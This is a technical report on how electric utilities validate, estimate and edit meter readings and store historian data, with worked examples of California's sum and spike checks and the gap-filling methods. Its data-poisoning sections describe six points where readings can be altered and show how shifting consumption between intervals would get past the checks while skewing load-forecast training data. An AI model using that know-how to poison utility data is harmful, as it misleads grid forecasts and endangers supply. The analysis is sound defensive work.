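# Meter data validation, estimation and editing, and data historian integrity at electric utilities

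## The path from meters and sensors to model training data

Electric utilities use validation, estimation and editing (VEE) to check customers' meter readings, fill gaps and correct errors before sending out bills. A data historian is a database that stores time-stamped measurements from the control systems that run substations and power lines. Utilities built VEE for billing and historians for operations, but they now also use the records from both to train machine-learning models, which find patterns in past data and apply them to new data, for example to predict tomorrow's electricity demand.

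This second use came late. The original business case for smart meters was fewer truck trips and an end to manual meter reading, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Leveraging AMI Networks and Data* (2019), and more than a decade later utilities were still learning what else they could do with the data. VEE therefore guarded against broken meters, lost messages and wrong bills. Whether it would also stop someone who deliberately changes readings to alter what a model learns depends a good deal on where along the data's path that person gains access.

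### From the meter to the bill

A smart meter keeps two records of the same energy. The register reading is a running total, like a car's odometer. Interval data is the energy used in each fixed period, commonly 15, 30 or 60 minutes. If a household uses 0.4 kilowatt-hours (kWh) between 17:00 and 17:15, the meter stores 0.4 for that interval, and its register moves from, say, 18,204.1 to 18,204.5. With 15-minute intervals, the meter records 96 values a day, where a traditional meter gave a single monthly total, as IEEE's *Meter reading* notes. The 96 values should add up to the day's change in the register, and one VEE check relies on this.

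*Scheduled Daily Bulk Read from AMI Head-End* (Simmins and Green, 2010) describes what happens next at one utility with advanced metering infrastructure (AMI), which consists of the meters, their network and the software behind them. The 17:00 value stays in the meter until the next request from the head-end system, the software that collects readings over the communications network. This utility's head-end sends a request every four hours. The request travels over a mesh of radios to a communications card inside the meter, which gets the reading from the measuring board and sends it back the same way. At 08:00 the next day, a batch program takes the past 24 hours of readings from the head-end, converts them to a standard format and queues them for the meter data management system (MDM), the database that runs VEE. That evening the MDM exports its results to the customer information system,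 which produces the bill.

Other utilities arrange the first part of the path differently. *Towards Incident Response Orchestration and Automation for the Advanced Metering Infrastructure* (Lekidis, Mavroeidis and Fysarakis, 2024) describes systems in which meters report over the cellular network and the head-end also does some validation. Large utilities may run several head-ends side by side, each serving many devices, according to Oracle's *Understanding Head End Systems*, part of the manual for a commercial MDM.

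That MDM receives the 0.4 kWh as an "initial measurement". Oracle's *About VEE* describes a sequence of rules that test the value, may replace it, and pass the result to a table of final measurements. The initial record keeps the value from both before and after VEE. A utility can set strict rules for readings from the head-end, looser ones for values that an employee types in, and few or none for values that the system has estimated.

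In Simmins and Green's account, the head-end also sends a raw copy of the readings directly to an operational data store, which is part of the utility's data warehouse and feeds a data-mining tool. The MDM sends its validated output to the same store. An analyst who queries the store for last year's readings to train a model could therefore get values that have been through VEE or values that have not, depending on which copy the query returns.

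### From the sensor to the historian

Operational measurements take a different route. One example is the current on a feeder, a line that carries power from a substation to perhaps a thousand customers. A current transformer around the line produces a smaller current proportional to the feeder's. With a ratio of 600 to 5, a feeder current of 360 amperes becomes 3 amperes. A relay or remote terminal unit in the substation digitizes this smaller current and scales the value back to 360. The control system, usually called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), collects the value every few seconds, shows it to operators and raises an alarm if it passes a limit.

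An interface program then copies the value to the historian, which stores it under a tag (a named measurement stream) with a time stamp and a quality flag that marks the value as good, doubtful or replaced. Most historians drop some values to save space. Many utilities also keep a second copy of the data on the office network so engineers can query it without accessing the control system.

No customer's bill depends on the 360 amperes, and this route has no standard stage equivalent to VEE, so wrong values can last a long time. At the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for 90% of the state's load, faulty input data caused most of the pricing anomalies in the real-time market. Some problems could escape the existing rule-based checks for over six months, according to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). A model trained before these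 errors were caught would have learned from them, even though they were not attacks.

### What the models learn from

The two routes meet in the training extract, the copy of meter or historian data used to train a model. For a load forecast, an analyst might sum the interval readings of all customers on a feeder for each hour, then attach the feeder's measured current, the temperature and the day of the week to each total. Past load, time and weather are the usual inputs, according to *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025). The weather data often comes from an outside supplier over an external connection, which makes it easier to intercept than the utility's internal measurements.

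ERCOT archives meter data, SCADA measurements and market records on separate systems that belong to different departments, and it describes much of its data as incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access. Analysts who build an extract from such sources have to do a lot of gap-filling and filtering themselves, which may hide unusual values.

Load forecasting is the best documented use. ERCOT runs models that use operational data to forecast, up to a week ahead and with hourly updates, how much charge the grid's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. Forecasts from smart-meter readings have a longer history. *Using Smart Meter Data to Forecast Grid Scale Electricity Demand* (Stanway and Wexler, 2019) described a system that was already in use for the Texas grid. Utility Dive (2026) reports that Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, is building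 a custom forecasting model with Google. Its finance chief, Tami Wilson, said that an error of one degree in the temperature forecast can shift demand by about 100 megawatts (MW), and that running short on a very hot or cold day could cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power.

Equipment monitoring looks for signs that a transformer or cable is about to fail. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI to find potential equipment problems before they affect customers, but it did not say what data it uses. Theft detection compares a customer's consumption with patterns from known cases. ERCOT lists it only as a possible use of machine learning, which is weaker evidence than there is for forecasting. Some utilities also sort customers into groups. CDE Lightband clusters smart-meter data so it can offer a thermostat program to perhaps 20,000 likely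 customers instead of all 86,000, according to the American Public Power Association.

New York's Public Service Commission did not know how widely the state's utilities used AI, so in September 2026 it ordered them to file a complete inventory of their AI uses. The first filings were due within 60 days, with further reports twice a year, and each must state what kind of model the utility uses (The News International, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*, 2026). An expert quoted in Wilden's *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (2026) thought that most utilities could not reconstruct what data an AI system had read. Such a utility would struggle to identify which models had been trained on readings that later proved false.

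### Data poisoning and ordinary tampering

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change what a model learns. In the definition used by the US standards institute NIST (2025), the attacker controls part of the training data and inserts or modifies examples in it. NIST distinguishes this from evasion, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a model that is already trained. In the notation of *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026), a trained model $f$ turns an input $x$ into an output $f(x)$, and an evasion attack replaces $x$ with $x + \Delta x$. Poisoning instead changes $f$ by altering the data used to train it.

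Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025) point out in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* that a poisoned model gives bad answers until someone retrains it, whereas an evasion attack spoils one output at a time. (Retraining won't help if the altered values are still in the archive.) They add that researchers have studied poisoning of power-system models less than evasion, partly because they assume that training data is safer than live data.

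In their own experiment, Agah and colleagues attacked neural networks that choose how much each power plant should generate. The training set was 200 examples from a simulated grid, and the attacker could change each demand figure by up to 75%. Two of the three designs then produced schedules that broke the grid's physical limits. The third, which has those limits built in, stayed within them, but its schedules moved away from the cheapest one. Agah and colleagues judged changes of 75% hard to spot because most values in their data set were very small. That may not be true of a utility's records, so the result is better evidence of what poisoning can do to a model than of how easily it would get past the utility's checks.

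An attacker who raises load values in a forecasting model's training data causes it to overestimate demand, which wastes money, and one who lowers them causes it to underestimate demand, which raises the risk of brownouts, according to *A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025). The paper simulates such attacks by picking $k$% of the load values at random and changing each by $p$%. If an attacker lowers 10% of the values by 20%, the average falls by $0.10 \times 0.20 = 2\%$. The forecasts of a linear regression fitted by least squares change in proportion to the load values it learns from, so they also come out about 2% low. For a utility with a demand of 5,000 MW, this is 100 MW, as much as Santee Cooper's one-degree error.

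NIST also distinguishes attacks by their aim. Some make a model worse in general, as in the example just given, while others change its answer only in chosen cases. In a backdoor attack, the poisoner plants a pattern in the training data and later puts the same pattern in the finished model's input. A theft detector might learn from doctored examples that a small dip in the readings at 3:00 every night indicates an honest customer, and anyone who could produce that dip would then avoid detection.

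Most people who tamper with a meter only want a lower bill. Their false readings may still end up in a training extract and distort a forecast, as Lekidis and colleagues warn, but that is a side effect. A thief has to reduce the total recorded consumption, while someone trying to poison the training data can keep the total the same by moving consumption between intervals. For example, they could subtract 0.1 kWh from each of the 16 intervals between 17:00 and 21:00 and add the 1.6 kWh back during the night. Under a flat tariff the bill stays the same, the intervals still add up to the register reading, and the customer has no reason to complain. Doing this to 1,000 homes would lower the evening peak in the training data by 400 kW.

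### Six alteration points

The path from meter or sensor to training set has six alteration points, which are places where someone can change a value. Points 1 to 4 are on the meter's route, point 5 is on the sensor's route, and both routes end at point 6. Generally, the later a point is on the meter's route, the fewer checks remain after it and the more customers' records one person can change there.

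1. The meter. The customer lives next to it. Field employees, the manufacturer and any intruder who manages to load new firmware can also change what it records. Every later check still lies ahead: the VEE rules, statistical detectors, and the balance check, which compares a feeder or transformer meter with the sum of the customer meters below it plus losses. But a customer who wires around the meter lowers the register and the intervals together, so comparing the two finds nothing.

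2. The communications path. An outside intruder may reach it by radio or through the telephone carrier, and a vendor that runs the network for the utility has access already. Encryption is the main obstacle. The same checks lie ahead as at point 1, and here the register is more useful, because the meter still holds the true total and a later register reading that arrives intact will disagree with false intervals. Lekidis and colleagues note that an attacker would have to keep altering many readings in a row to achieve much.

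3. The head-end before VEE. Employees who administer it have access, as do vendors who host or support it and intruders who steal a password from either. The head-end also configures meters and updates their software, so control of it can bring control of point 1 at thousands of homes. VEE and the balance check still lie ahead for readings that go on to the MDM. Readings in the raw copy that goes straight to the data store skip VEE.

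4. The MDM after VEE. Billing staff edit readings here as part of their job, and database administrators, the software vendor or an intruder with their credentials can do so too. Customers can't. The value has already passed the main rules, and an edit may face only the looser ones. What remains is the audit trail (the log of who changed a record, when, and from what value to what value), the balance check if the utility runs it on final data, and the customer, who may dispute a bill that looks wrong.

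5. The historian. Control engineers, historian administrators and vendors with remote support accounts can reach it, and so can an intruder who gets in from the office network. Customers have no access. Point 5 also covers values that someone falsifies earlier, at the sensor or in the control system, since the historian stores these as ordinary measurements. VEE plays no part here. The remaining checks are the quality flag, the historian's own audit trail where the utility has switched it on, and any comparison that an engineer makes with neighboring tags or with meter totals.

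6. The training extract. Analysts and data scientists handle it, often along with a contractor or a cloud provider, and an intruder may find it less well guarded than the databases it came from. Agah and colleagues single out a step of this kind, the transfer of training data from one program to another, as a way in. VEE and the historian's controls now lie upstream and cannot see a change made here. What is left is whatever the modeling team does itself, such as comparing the extract with its source or testing the model on data from elsewhere. ERCOT warns that data nobody used to consider sensitive may need more security once a model uses it for critical decisions, and that this will add cost.

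## Validation rules for interval meter data

Validation, the first part of VEE, is a series of tests that a batch of readings must pass before it is used for billing. Groups of utilities and their new competitors wrote the American versions of these tests between 1997 and 2000, when several states were opening their retail electricity markets.

### Where the rules came from

In California's new market, called direct access, a customer could buy electricity from an independent supplier while the local utility still owned the wires. The supplier could also take over the meter or hire a third company to read it. Before this, a reading had mostly stayed inside one company. Now each company relied on the same reading, which a competitor might have collected, to determine what the supplier charged the customer, what the utility charged for its wires and how much energy the supplier had to pay for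 in the wholesale market.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's private utilities, gave "meter data management agents" the job of running VEE on raw meter readings and making the results available to the other companies. The utility or the supplier could do this itself or pay a subcontractor.

Interim rules date from 1997. A working group of utilities, suppliers, meter manufacturers and consumer representatives spent the first half of 1998 developing permanent ones, according to the CPUC's *Decision Regarding Permanent Standards For Metering And Meter Data* (1998). Recommendations needed two-thirds of the votes, and only one member voted against the one on VEE. The group had agreed on six principles for these rules, none of which concerned security. The first two were fairness in the marketplace and good data, and the rest dealt with cost and practicality,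 for example that a solution should fit the size of the problem.

The group made 11 changes to the interim rules for interval data, seven of them optional. Several of the optional changes reduced false alarms. For instance, data from customers who used very little electricity kept failing the spike check because of a few stray counts, so the group added a minimum below which an agent could skip the check.

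The CPUC's *Direct Access Standards for Metering and Meter Data in California* (1999) collected the adopted rules in one document, which the utilities then incorporated into their tariffs. It also required agents to post 80% of interval readings, already validated, within a day of the scheduled reading date and 99% within five days. Either no more than 10% of accounts could contain estimated data, or estimates could make up no more than 1% of all the data. An agent whose checks rejected many good readings would have struggled to meet these limits, which probably helps explain why some of the validation thresholds are so loose.

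Other states faced the same problem, and in March 2000 a national group set out to write a common version. The Edison Electric Institute, a trade association of utilities, sponsored the resulting *Uniform Business Practices for Unbundled Electricity Metering* (2000) with three groups representing energy suppliers and marketers. The national group used the California rules as a reference and kept much of the VEE text word for word. The document has no legal force of its own, so a state could adopt, change or ignore it.

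### The California checks in order

The CPUC's *Standards for Validating, Editing, and Estimating Monthly and Interval Data*, an attachment to the 1999 document, sorts interval data into four kinds. Raw data has not been through VEE. Valid data has passed every required check, or has failed one but proved correct, in which case it is called "verified". Estimated data is a calculated replacement for readings that were not valid. The agent must run every check, even on data that has already failed one.

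The agent makes some checks while collecting the readings. It first synchronizes its own equipment with the national time standard, then compares the meter's identification with the one it expects. This comparison catches an identification the meter reported wrongly, a replaced meter, or data from a different meter.

The agent next checks the meter's clock, which passes if it is within 3 minutes of the standard. If it is further off, the agent must reset it, and after three failed months in a row someone must inspect the meter. The agent also counts the intervals. Thirty days of 15-minute readings should contain 2,880 values, and a meter that returns 2,881 has a clock that runs fast. A wrong clock doesn't change the total, but it assigns energy to the wrong interval. This matters if the price changes by the hour or if the data is used to train a model of when people use electricity.

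Many meters of the time produced a pulse for each fixed amount of energy, and a recorder counted the pulses in every interval. An overflow occurs when there are more pulses than the recorder can count. The likely causes are a wrong scaling factor in the meter, a transformer of the wrong size or broken hardware. Even a single overflow means that the meter needs a physical test.

Technicians sometimes put a meter into test mode and run an artificial load through it. The test mode check keeps this load off the customer's bill. If the meter has no record of the customer's real usage during the test, the agent reports zero, which counts as valid data under the rules. This makes the bill slightly too low, but the error is tolerated. Anyone who later trains a model on the record, however, will see an hour of zero usage with no sign that the figure is artificial.

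The remaining checks do most of the work. The sum check compares the intervals with the register. The agent adds up the intervals between two register readings and accepts them if

$$\left|\sum_i x_i - (R_{\text{stop}} - R_{\text{start}})\right| \le 2M$$

where $x_i$ is the energy in interval $i$, $R_{\text{start}}$ and $R_{\text{stop}}$ are the two register readings converted to kWh, and $M$ is the meter multiplier. Large customers draw too much power to run directly through a meter, so transformers scale down the current and sometimes the voltage. $M$ is the product of the two ratios. A house usually has no such transformers, so $M$ is 1 and the allowed difference is 2 kWh. For a factory with a multiplier of 80 it is 160 kWh.

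ERCOT's *2025 TDSP AMS Data Practices Matrix* (2025), a comparison of practices at five Texas utilities, explains this allowance. Registers shown in whole numbers drop the fraction, so 20.01 and 20.99 both appear as 20, and a customer who used 0.98 kWh between the two readings seems to have used nothing. Dropped fractions can therefore cause an error of almost one unit. The allowance's second unit leaves some room for timing differences, since the agent may read the register at 1:12 while the first interval began at 1:00.

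According to the CPUC, the sum check is meant to find wrong transformer ratios and meter constants. Where the meter and recorder are separate devices, it is also meant to find crossed wires or a faulty relay between them. In a smart meter, the interval data and the register reading come from the same device, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that the measurement is right.

The spike check looks for a single interval that is much too high. For each day from midnight to midnight, the agent takes the highest interval $P_1$ and the third-highest $P_3$ and accepts the data if

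$$\frac{P_1 - P_3}{P_3} \le 1.8$$

The highest interval can be up to 2.8 times the third-highest and still pass. The agent skips the check if $P_1$ is 10 pulses or fewer. The expected causes of a spike are transmission errors and meter tests, but real spikes also happen, especially when power returns after an outage and heaters and refrigerators all start at once. Because the check compares the highest interval with the third-highest, it can find one or two false peaks in a day. If three intervals are wrong by the same amount, the comparison uses one of the wrong values and all three pass. There is no equivalent test for a single interval that is much too low.

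The reactive-energy check applies mainly to businesses. Motors and transformers draw reactive energy, which flows back and forth on the wires without doing any work, and some meters record it in a separate channel. If a meter shows zero ordinary energy in an interval but more than 4 pulses of reactive energy, equipment was evidently running and the meter probably failed to measure the ordinary energy it used. The agent has to run this check only if the customer's bill depends on both quantities.

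At the end of the billing month the agent compares the customer's average daily usage $C$ with a historical average $H$. This is the high/low usage check, and the month passes if

$$|H - C| \le 0.5H$$

$H$ comes from the same billing month last year or, if there is no such record, from the previous month. The check does not apply to new customers with no history. The calculation leaves out estimated values, although the agent may repeat it with them included. The check is meant to find meters that run fast or slow, wrong constants, energy diversion (theft of electricity) and dropped phases.

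The 50% limit is poorly suited to detecting a lost phase. Larger customers receive power over three wires, or phases, and a meter that loses one of them misses about a third of the energy if the load is evenly spread. A 33% drop is well inside the limit, so the check would flag the fault only if the customer also used less than last year or the meter had lost two phases. The month's readings then become the reference for the following year.

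The rules for meters that give only a monthly total are looser still and accept anything from 40% to 200% of the historical average. The agent may instead compare a customer with similar customers nearby whose meters were due for reading a day earlier, an option the interval rules lack. This accounts for the weather, but the CPUC had not yet worked out how many customers an area would need for the comparison to be reliable.

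### One customer-day through the sum and spike checks

Suppose a house uses 0.15 kWh in each of the 24 intervals from midnight to 06:00 and 0.25 kWh in each of the 44 intervals from 06:00 to 17:00. In the 16 intervals from 17:00 to 21:00, it uses 0.70 kWh in each of 13 intervals, and 0.90, 1.00 and 1.10 kWh in the three when the oven is on. It then uses 0.30 kWh in each of the last 12 intervals of the day. The total is 30.3 kWh. The register moves from 52,310.8 to 52,341.1, but it reports whole numbers, rounded down, so the agent sees 52,310 and 52,341 and calculates 31 kWh.

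The day passes the sum check because the difference, $31 - 30.3 = 0.7$, is less than 2. It also passes the spike check because $(1.10 - 0.90)/0.90 = 0.22$, which is less than 1.8.

If an error between the meter and the MDM moves the decimal point in one interval's value, making it ten times too large, the effect depends on which interval it is.

| Error in one interval | Sum of intervals (kWh) | Difference from register (limit 2) | Spike ratio (limit 1.8) | Result |
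|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.30 | 0.70 | 0.22 | Passes both |
| 0.15 arrives as 1.50 | 31.65 | 0.65 | 0.50 | Passes both |
| 0.30 arrives as 3.00 | 33.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | Fails the spike check only |
| 0.70 arrives as 7.00 | 36.60 | 5.60 | 6.00 | Fails both |

The tenfold error in a night interval passes validation, and because of rounding it brings the sum slightly closer to the register reading than the correct values did. In the third row, the sum check passes exactly at its limit, but the spike check fails.

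How often the agent runs the sum check also matters. The limit for this house is 2 kWh whether the two register readings are a day apart or a month apart. That is about 7% of one day's energy but only 0.2% of a month's. An error of 0.1 kWh a day would never show up in daily checks, yet after 30 days it adds up to 3 kWh and will usually fail a monthly one. But a failed monthly check shows only that there is an error somewhere among 2,880 values.

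### How much the thresholds vary

The California rules give no reason for the spike limit of 1.8 or the high/low limit of 50%, and other groups that started from the same text chose different limits. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Arizona Validating, Editing, and Estimating (VEE) Monthly and Interval Data* (2000) is a working draft that still shows the changes to the California wording.

| Check | California, 1999 | Uniform Business Practices, 2000 | Arizona draft, 2000 |
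|---|---|---|---|
| Meter clock | Within 3 minutes | Within 3 minutes | Within 3 minutes |
| Largest clock error before the data needs full estimation | 75 minutes | 55 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Sum check | 2 multipliers | 2 multipliers | 1.5 multipliers |
| Spike check | Highest at most 2.8 times the third-highest | Same as California | Highest at most 1.8 times the sixth-highest |
| Reactive-energy check | 4 pulses | 4 pulses | 10 pulses |
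| High/low usage check | Within 50% | Within 25% | Within 25% |

These differences are large enough to change the results. The 25% limit would flag a meter that had lost one of its three phases. Arizona's spike check would flag the night-time error in the example, because 1.50 is 2.1 times the sixth-highest value of 0.70, but would still pass the correct day, which has a ratio of 1.6.

Stricter limits also reject more good data. If a household is out all day and then runs the oven and the dryer for an hour, only four or five intervals are high, so the sixth-highest may be less than half the peak. These correct readings would fail Arizona's check, though not California's, and an employee would have to review them. Arizona's group planned to review its rules six months after they took effect, so it evidently didn't expect every number to be right at first.

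### Faults, and one kind of theft

The stated purpose of the California rules is to identify "things that can go wrong at the meter/recorder", and the Uniform Business Practices use the same words. Nearly all the listed causes are accidental, such as a drifting clock, a wrong constant or a garbled transmission. Energy diversion is the only deliberate act listed for the interval checks, and it appears only under the high/low usage check. A customer who diverts 40% of their electricity stays within California's limit for that check but exceeds the 25% limit in the Uniform Business Practices.

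VEE was one defense against theft. According to the CPUC, the companies that read the meters also had to look for signs of theft and report them, and installers had to be able to recognize a meter that someone had tampered with. But these duties concern the customer's premises, and the validation rules don't cover deliberate changes to readings after they leave the meter. The rules also assume that the meter is correctly programmed. The CPUC says that the VEE rules do not describe how to verify the programming, and leaves this to the companies' general business practices.

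Stopping at these checks made sense for billing, because a company that loses money to a false reading has a reason to investigate. It is unclear whether they would also catch data poisoning, which may leave every bill the same.

### Customers with irregular usage

Some customers' data constantly fails the checks even though their meters work. A factory with its own generator, for example, may draw almost nothing from the grid for weeks, then a great deal for an hour while the generator is down. To avoid reviewing such data by hand every month, the agent can classify the customer as an "irregular usage customer" and adapt the checks.

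A customer gets this status either when their data fails a check for three months in a row and the agent confirms each time that the usage was real, or when their supplier or previous agent notifies the new agent that the pattern is irregular. The rules don't require any evidence in the second case.

After that, the agent can raise the spike limit above 1.8 or change the 10-pulse minimum. It can widen the 50% band of the high/low check, or compare the month with the minimum and maximum of the past year instead. It may skip the reactive-energy check, but it has to keep some form of the other two. The rules don't limit how far it can loosen them. Data that passes a modified check counts as valid and needs no mark to show that it would have failed the standard one, so an analyst who receives the data later can't tell from the readings which check they passed.

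The agent must tell both the supplier and the utility about the customer's status and the modified checks, and must review temporary cases once a year. The CPUC's example is a factory that adds a second shift and fails the high/low check for the first 12 months. Today a household with a new electric car could fail it too. If the household used 15 kWh a day before and the car adds 10, its usage has risen by 67%. Arizona's draft is stricter about who decides, and adds that the utility, the supplier and the meter-reading company must agree case by case on what counts as irregular.

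### Data that nobody bills from

The California rules do not require validation of data provided "for informational purposes only", meaning data that nobody uses for billing. The Edison Electric Institute document extends this exemption to data used to analyze the distribution system. It leaves validation requirements up to whoever uses the data, subject to any rules the regulator has set.

Validating only billing data made sense in 1999, because validation costs money and a wrong value in an engineer's study did little harm. The CPUC knew that meter data had other uses, and its 1999 standard required agents to give other market participants the data they needed for settlement, scheduling and forecasting. But those readings had already gone through VEE for billing.

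A training extract gets the same benefit if it comes from the final readings the utility used for billing. If it comes from the head-end's raw copy, the rules don't require anyone to have checked it. The rules cover only ordinary and reactive energy, not voltage readings or extra channels that a meter records but the tariff doesn't use.

The exemption also covers meters on feeders and transformers, since utilities don't bill customers from them. Balance checks rely on these meters, so a utility could run every customer's readings through eight checks and then compare the total with an unchecked feeder measurement.

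Under the wording of the Uniform Business Practices, a utility that trains a load forecast on unbilled data decides for itself what validation the data needs. Some utilities may have good internal standards for this, but the VEE rules don't include any.

### Practice in 2026

The old American rules are still in use. ERCOT's comparison of five Texas utilities, which the utilities updated in June 2025, includes the companies that serve Dallas and Houston. Several of the five cite the Uniform Business Practices as their validation guideline. Four still allow a difference of two meter multipliers in the sum check, while the fifth, Lubbock's city utility, sets a limit of 1% instead.

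For the house in the example, 1% of a day's energy is 0.3 kWh, which is much stricter than 2 kWh and would catch the night-time error. The 1% tolerance also requires a register that reports fractions of a kWh, because with whole numbers even the correct day would fail. Over a month, 1% of 900 kWh is 9 kWh, so a monthly check would be looser in Lubbock than elsewhere in Texas, but Lubbock validates its register readings daily.

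ERCOT requires a complete set of 96 values for each customer and day and rejects files with gaps. However, the Houston utility CenterPoint and Texas-New Mexico Power do not validate zero intervals, and AEP treats zeros like any other value. Lubbock checks for zero consumption only after it has disconnected a meter. A meter that wrongly reports zero for an hour would therefore pass unless the missing energy was large enough to fail the sum check.

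Oncor, which serves the Dallas area, has added a test for illegal reconnections. When it disconnects a customer for not paying, it reads the register again the next day. If the reading has gone up, someone may have restored the power.

It is unclear whether the 1999 thresholds still bind anyone in California in 2026. Southern California Edison revised *Qualifying as a Meter Data Management Agent* (1999), its guide for companies that want to validate meter data in its territory, in February 2013, so the scheme was still accepting applicants then.

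Australia has a national procedure with legal force, and it changes far more often. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the main electricity market, makes the procedure under the National Electricity Rules. Part B covers validation and the replacement of missing data, and it applies to all companies that provide metering data for the market. AEMO's *Metrology Procedures and Unmetered Loads* page lists seven versions of Part B with start dates between June 2024 and December 2025. Version 8.0, which took effect on December 1, 2025, is the latest with a confirmed start date. AEMO has since posted versions 8.1 and 8.11, dated March and June 2026, but the page gives no start date for either.

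Validation rules may need to change when the interval length changes. In October 2021, Australia began settling its electricity market every five minutes instead of every half hour, and the version history in AEMO's *Metrology Procedure Part B* shows that AEMO updated the procedure for the change. A five-minute meter produces 288 values a day, and short bursts of usage stand out more. A kettle that runs for three minutes barely shows in a half-hour total but can dominate a five-minute one, so a spike limit that works for one interval length may give constant false alarms at another.

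Great Britain settles its electricity market in half-hour periods. For large customers, the companies that collect the data compare the half-hourly values with the advance on the meter's register, a test called meter advance reconciliation, which resembles California's sum check. Until recently, most homes didn't need this test because settlement used estimates of their half-hourly usage based on standard profiles. In October 2025 the country began moving homes and small businesses to settlement on their own half-hourly readings, and the change is due to finish in 2027. Until then, the method used depends on whether the customer has moved to the new system.

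Software has meanwhile made the thresholds configurable. Oracle's *Configuring VEE Rules* lists the checks that come with its MDM. They include sum, spike and high/low checks, as well as newer ones for duplicate readings, negative consumption, usage at a disconnected meter and customers whose readings have been estimates for a long time, among others. The zero-consumption check can account for outages, which avoids a false alarm for every house on a street that lost power. The utility chooses which rules to run and can set conditions for when each one applies, so two utilities with the same product may run very different checks.

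The largest departure from the 1999 rules is what Oracle calls dynamic comparison. The system keeps statistics for each customer's connection, including the average, median, minimum, maximum, standard deviation and number of zero values, and the utility writes its own formulas to compare new readings with them. It might flag any day whose total is more than three standard deviations from the average. For a house that averages 30 kWh a day with a standard deviation of 2, it would flag totals below 24 or above 36, a much narrower range than the 15 to 45 kWh that California's rule accepts for the monthly average. A house whose usage varies a lot would get a wider range, without anyone having to classify it as irregular.

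If false readings enter the history behind the validation formulas, they shift the average and widen the standard deviation, which makes similar readings more likely to pass later. None of the statistics that Oracle lists describes what time of day a customer uses energy, so a formula based on them could miss a day with a normal total and peak but usage at the wrong hours.

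## Estimation of missing and rejected readings

After validation, the record has gaps where readings never arrived or failed a check for no known reason. A bill with hourly prices needs a value for every interval, so the estimation step of VEE fills the gaps with calculated values. In California, the method depends on the length of the gap and how much good historical data the customer has.

### Gaps of up to two hours

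For a gap of two hours or less, the CPUC requires a straight line between the last valid interval before the gap and the first valid one after it. If these two values are $a$ and $b$, and $n$ intervals are missing, the $k$-th missing value is

$$x_k = a + \frac{k}{n+1}(b - a)$$

An interval with a power failure can't be an endpoint. If no valid interval follows the gap, the agent repeats the last valid value.

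Suppose the oven in the house from the previous section runs from 17:30 to 18:15. The readings from 16:45 to 18:45 are lost, so $n = 8$. The house used 0.25 kWh in the interval before the gap and 0.70 kWh in the one after it, so each estimate is 0.05 kWh higher than the last.

| Interval starting | Real use (kWh) | Estimate (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 16:45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 17:00 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 17:15 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
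| 17:30 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 17:45 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 18:00 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| 18:15 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 18:30 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Total | 6.05 | 3.80 |

The estimate leaves out 2.25 kWh, more than a third of the energy, and doesn't show the oven's usage. The agent may rerun the validation checks after estimating, but doesn't have to. If it did, this day would fail the sum check, which allows a difference of 2 kWh. The same method would have given exactly the right values at 3:00, when this house's usage is constant.

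### Longer gaps

For a gap of more than two hours, the agent builds a typical day from the customer's own history and copies the missing hours from it.

1. The agent finds the three nearest days that fall on the same weekday and have valid data, then averages them interval by interval. They can come from the current billing period, including days after the gap, or from the 90 days before it. If only two such days exist, the agent averages those, and if there is only one, the agent copies it.
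2. If there are none, the agent uses the three nearest "like days" instead, which means any weekdays for a weekday or any weekend days for a weekend. Again, two or one will do.
3. If there are no like days either, the agent takes the utility's load profile for that class of customer and scales it to the customer's usage this month, last month or last year. These profiles are hourly, so each 15-minute interval gets a quarter of the hour's energy.
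4. If there is no usable history at all, an employee estimates the values by hand and documents the assumptions.

Holidays use other holidays, or Sundays if there aren't enough. Days with a power failure don't count, since usage on those days isn't typical.

The CPUC's example uses Tuesday, June 2, 1998, in a billing period that runs from June 1 to June 30. The reference days are May 19, May 26 and June 9. June 16 is as close to June 2 as May 19 is, but the earlier day is used when two days are equally close.

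Suppose the house lost its readings from 17:00 to 21:00 on June 2. On each of the three reference days, it ran the oven for 45 minutes and used 0.90, 1.00 and 1.10 kWh in those three intervals, but the oven started at 17:30 on the first day, 18:15 on the second and 19:00 on the third. In the interval when the oven peaked on May 19, the house used 0.70 kWh on the other two days, so the estimate is $(1.10 + 0.70 + 0.70)/3 = 0.83$ kWh. The estimated four-hour total is 12.1 kWh, the same as on each reference day, but the highest estimate is 0.83 kWh instead of 1.10, and the short peak becomes a slight rise from 17:30 to 19:45.

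### Scaling to the register

If the agent has good register readings from before and after a long gap, it can use them to correct the total. The CPUC's *Interval Data VEE Technical Methods* gives the steps. The agent subtracts the sum of the valid intervals, $V$, from the energy on the register, $R$. What remains is the energy that the gap must contain. Dividing it by the sum of the estimates, $E$, gives a scaling factor,

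$$s = \frac{R - V}{E}$$

and the agent multiplies every estimate by $s$.

If June 2 was hot and the register advanced by 33.3 kWh, subtracting the 18.2 kWh in the valid intervals leaves 15.1 kWh for the gap. The factor is $15.1/12.1 = 1.25$, which raises the highest estimate from 0.83 to 1.04. The total is now right, but the shape still comes from three cooler days. If the register readings are a month apart and the month has several gaps, all the estimates share one factor, so some energy used on a hot evening may be assigned to a mild one.

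Scaling makes the intervals add up to the register reading, so repeating the sum check doesn't test whether the estimates are accurate. Scaling also transfers errors in the valid intervals to the estimates. If someone has lowered the valid intervals by 1.6 kWh, $R - V$ is 1.6 kWh too high, and so is the total of the estimates.

### Corrections to real readings

Sometimes the agent has a full set of readings but needs to adjust them. If a fast clock has added an extra interval to the month, the agent can drop the last one and scale up the rest to keep the total the same. It can also divide the readings from the meter's short intervals among 15-minute ones. In the CPUC's example, each of the meter's intervals really lasted 11 minutes, so the first corrected interval is the whole first reading plus 4/11 of the second.

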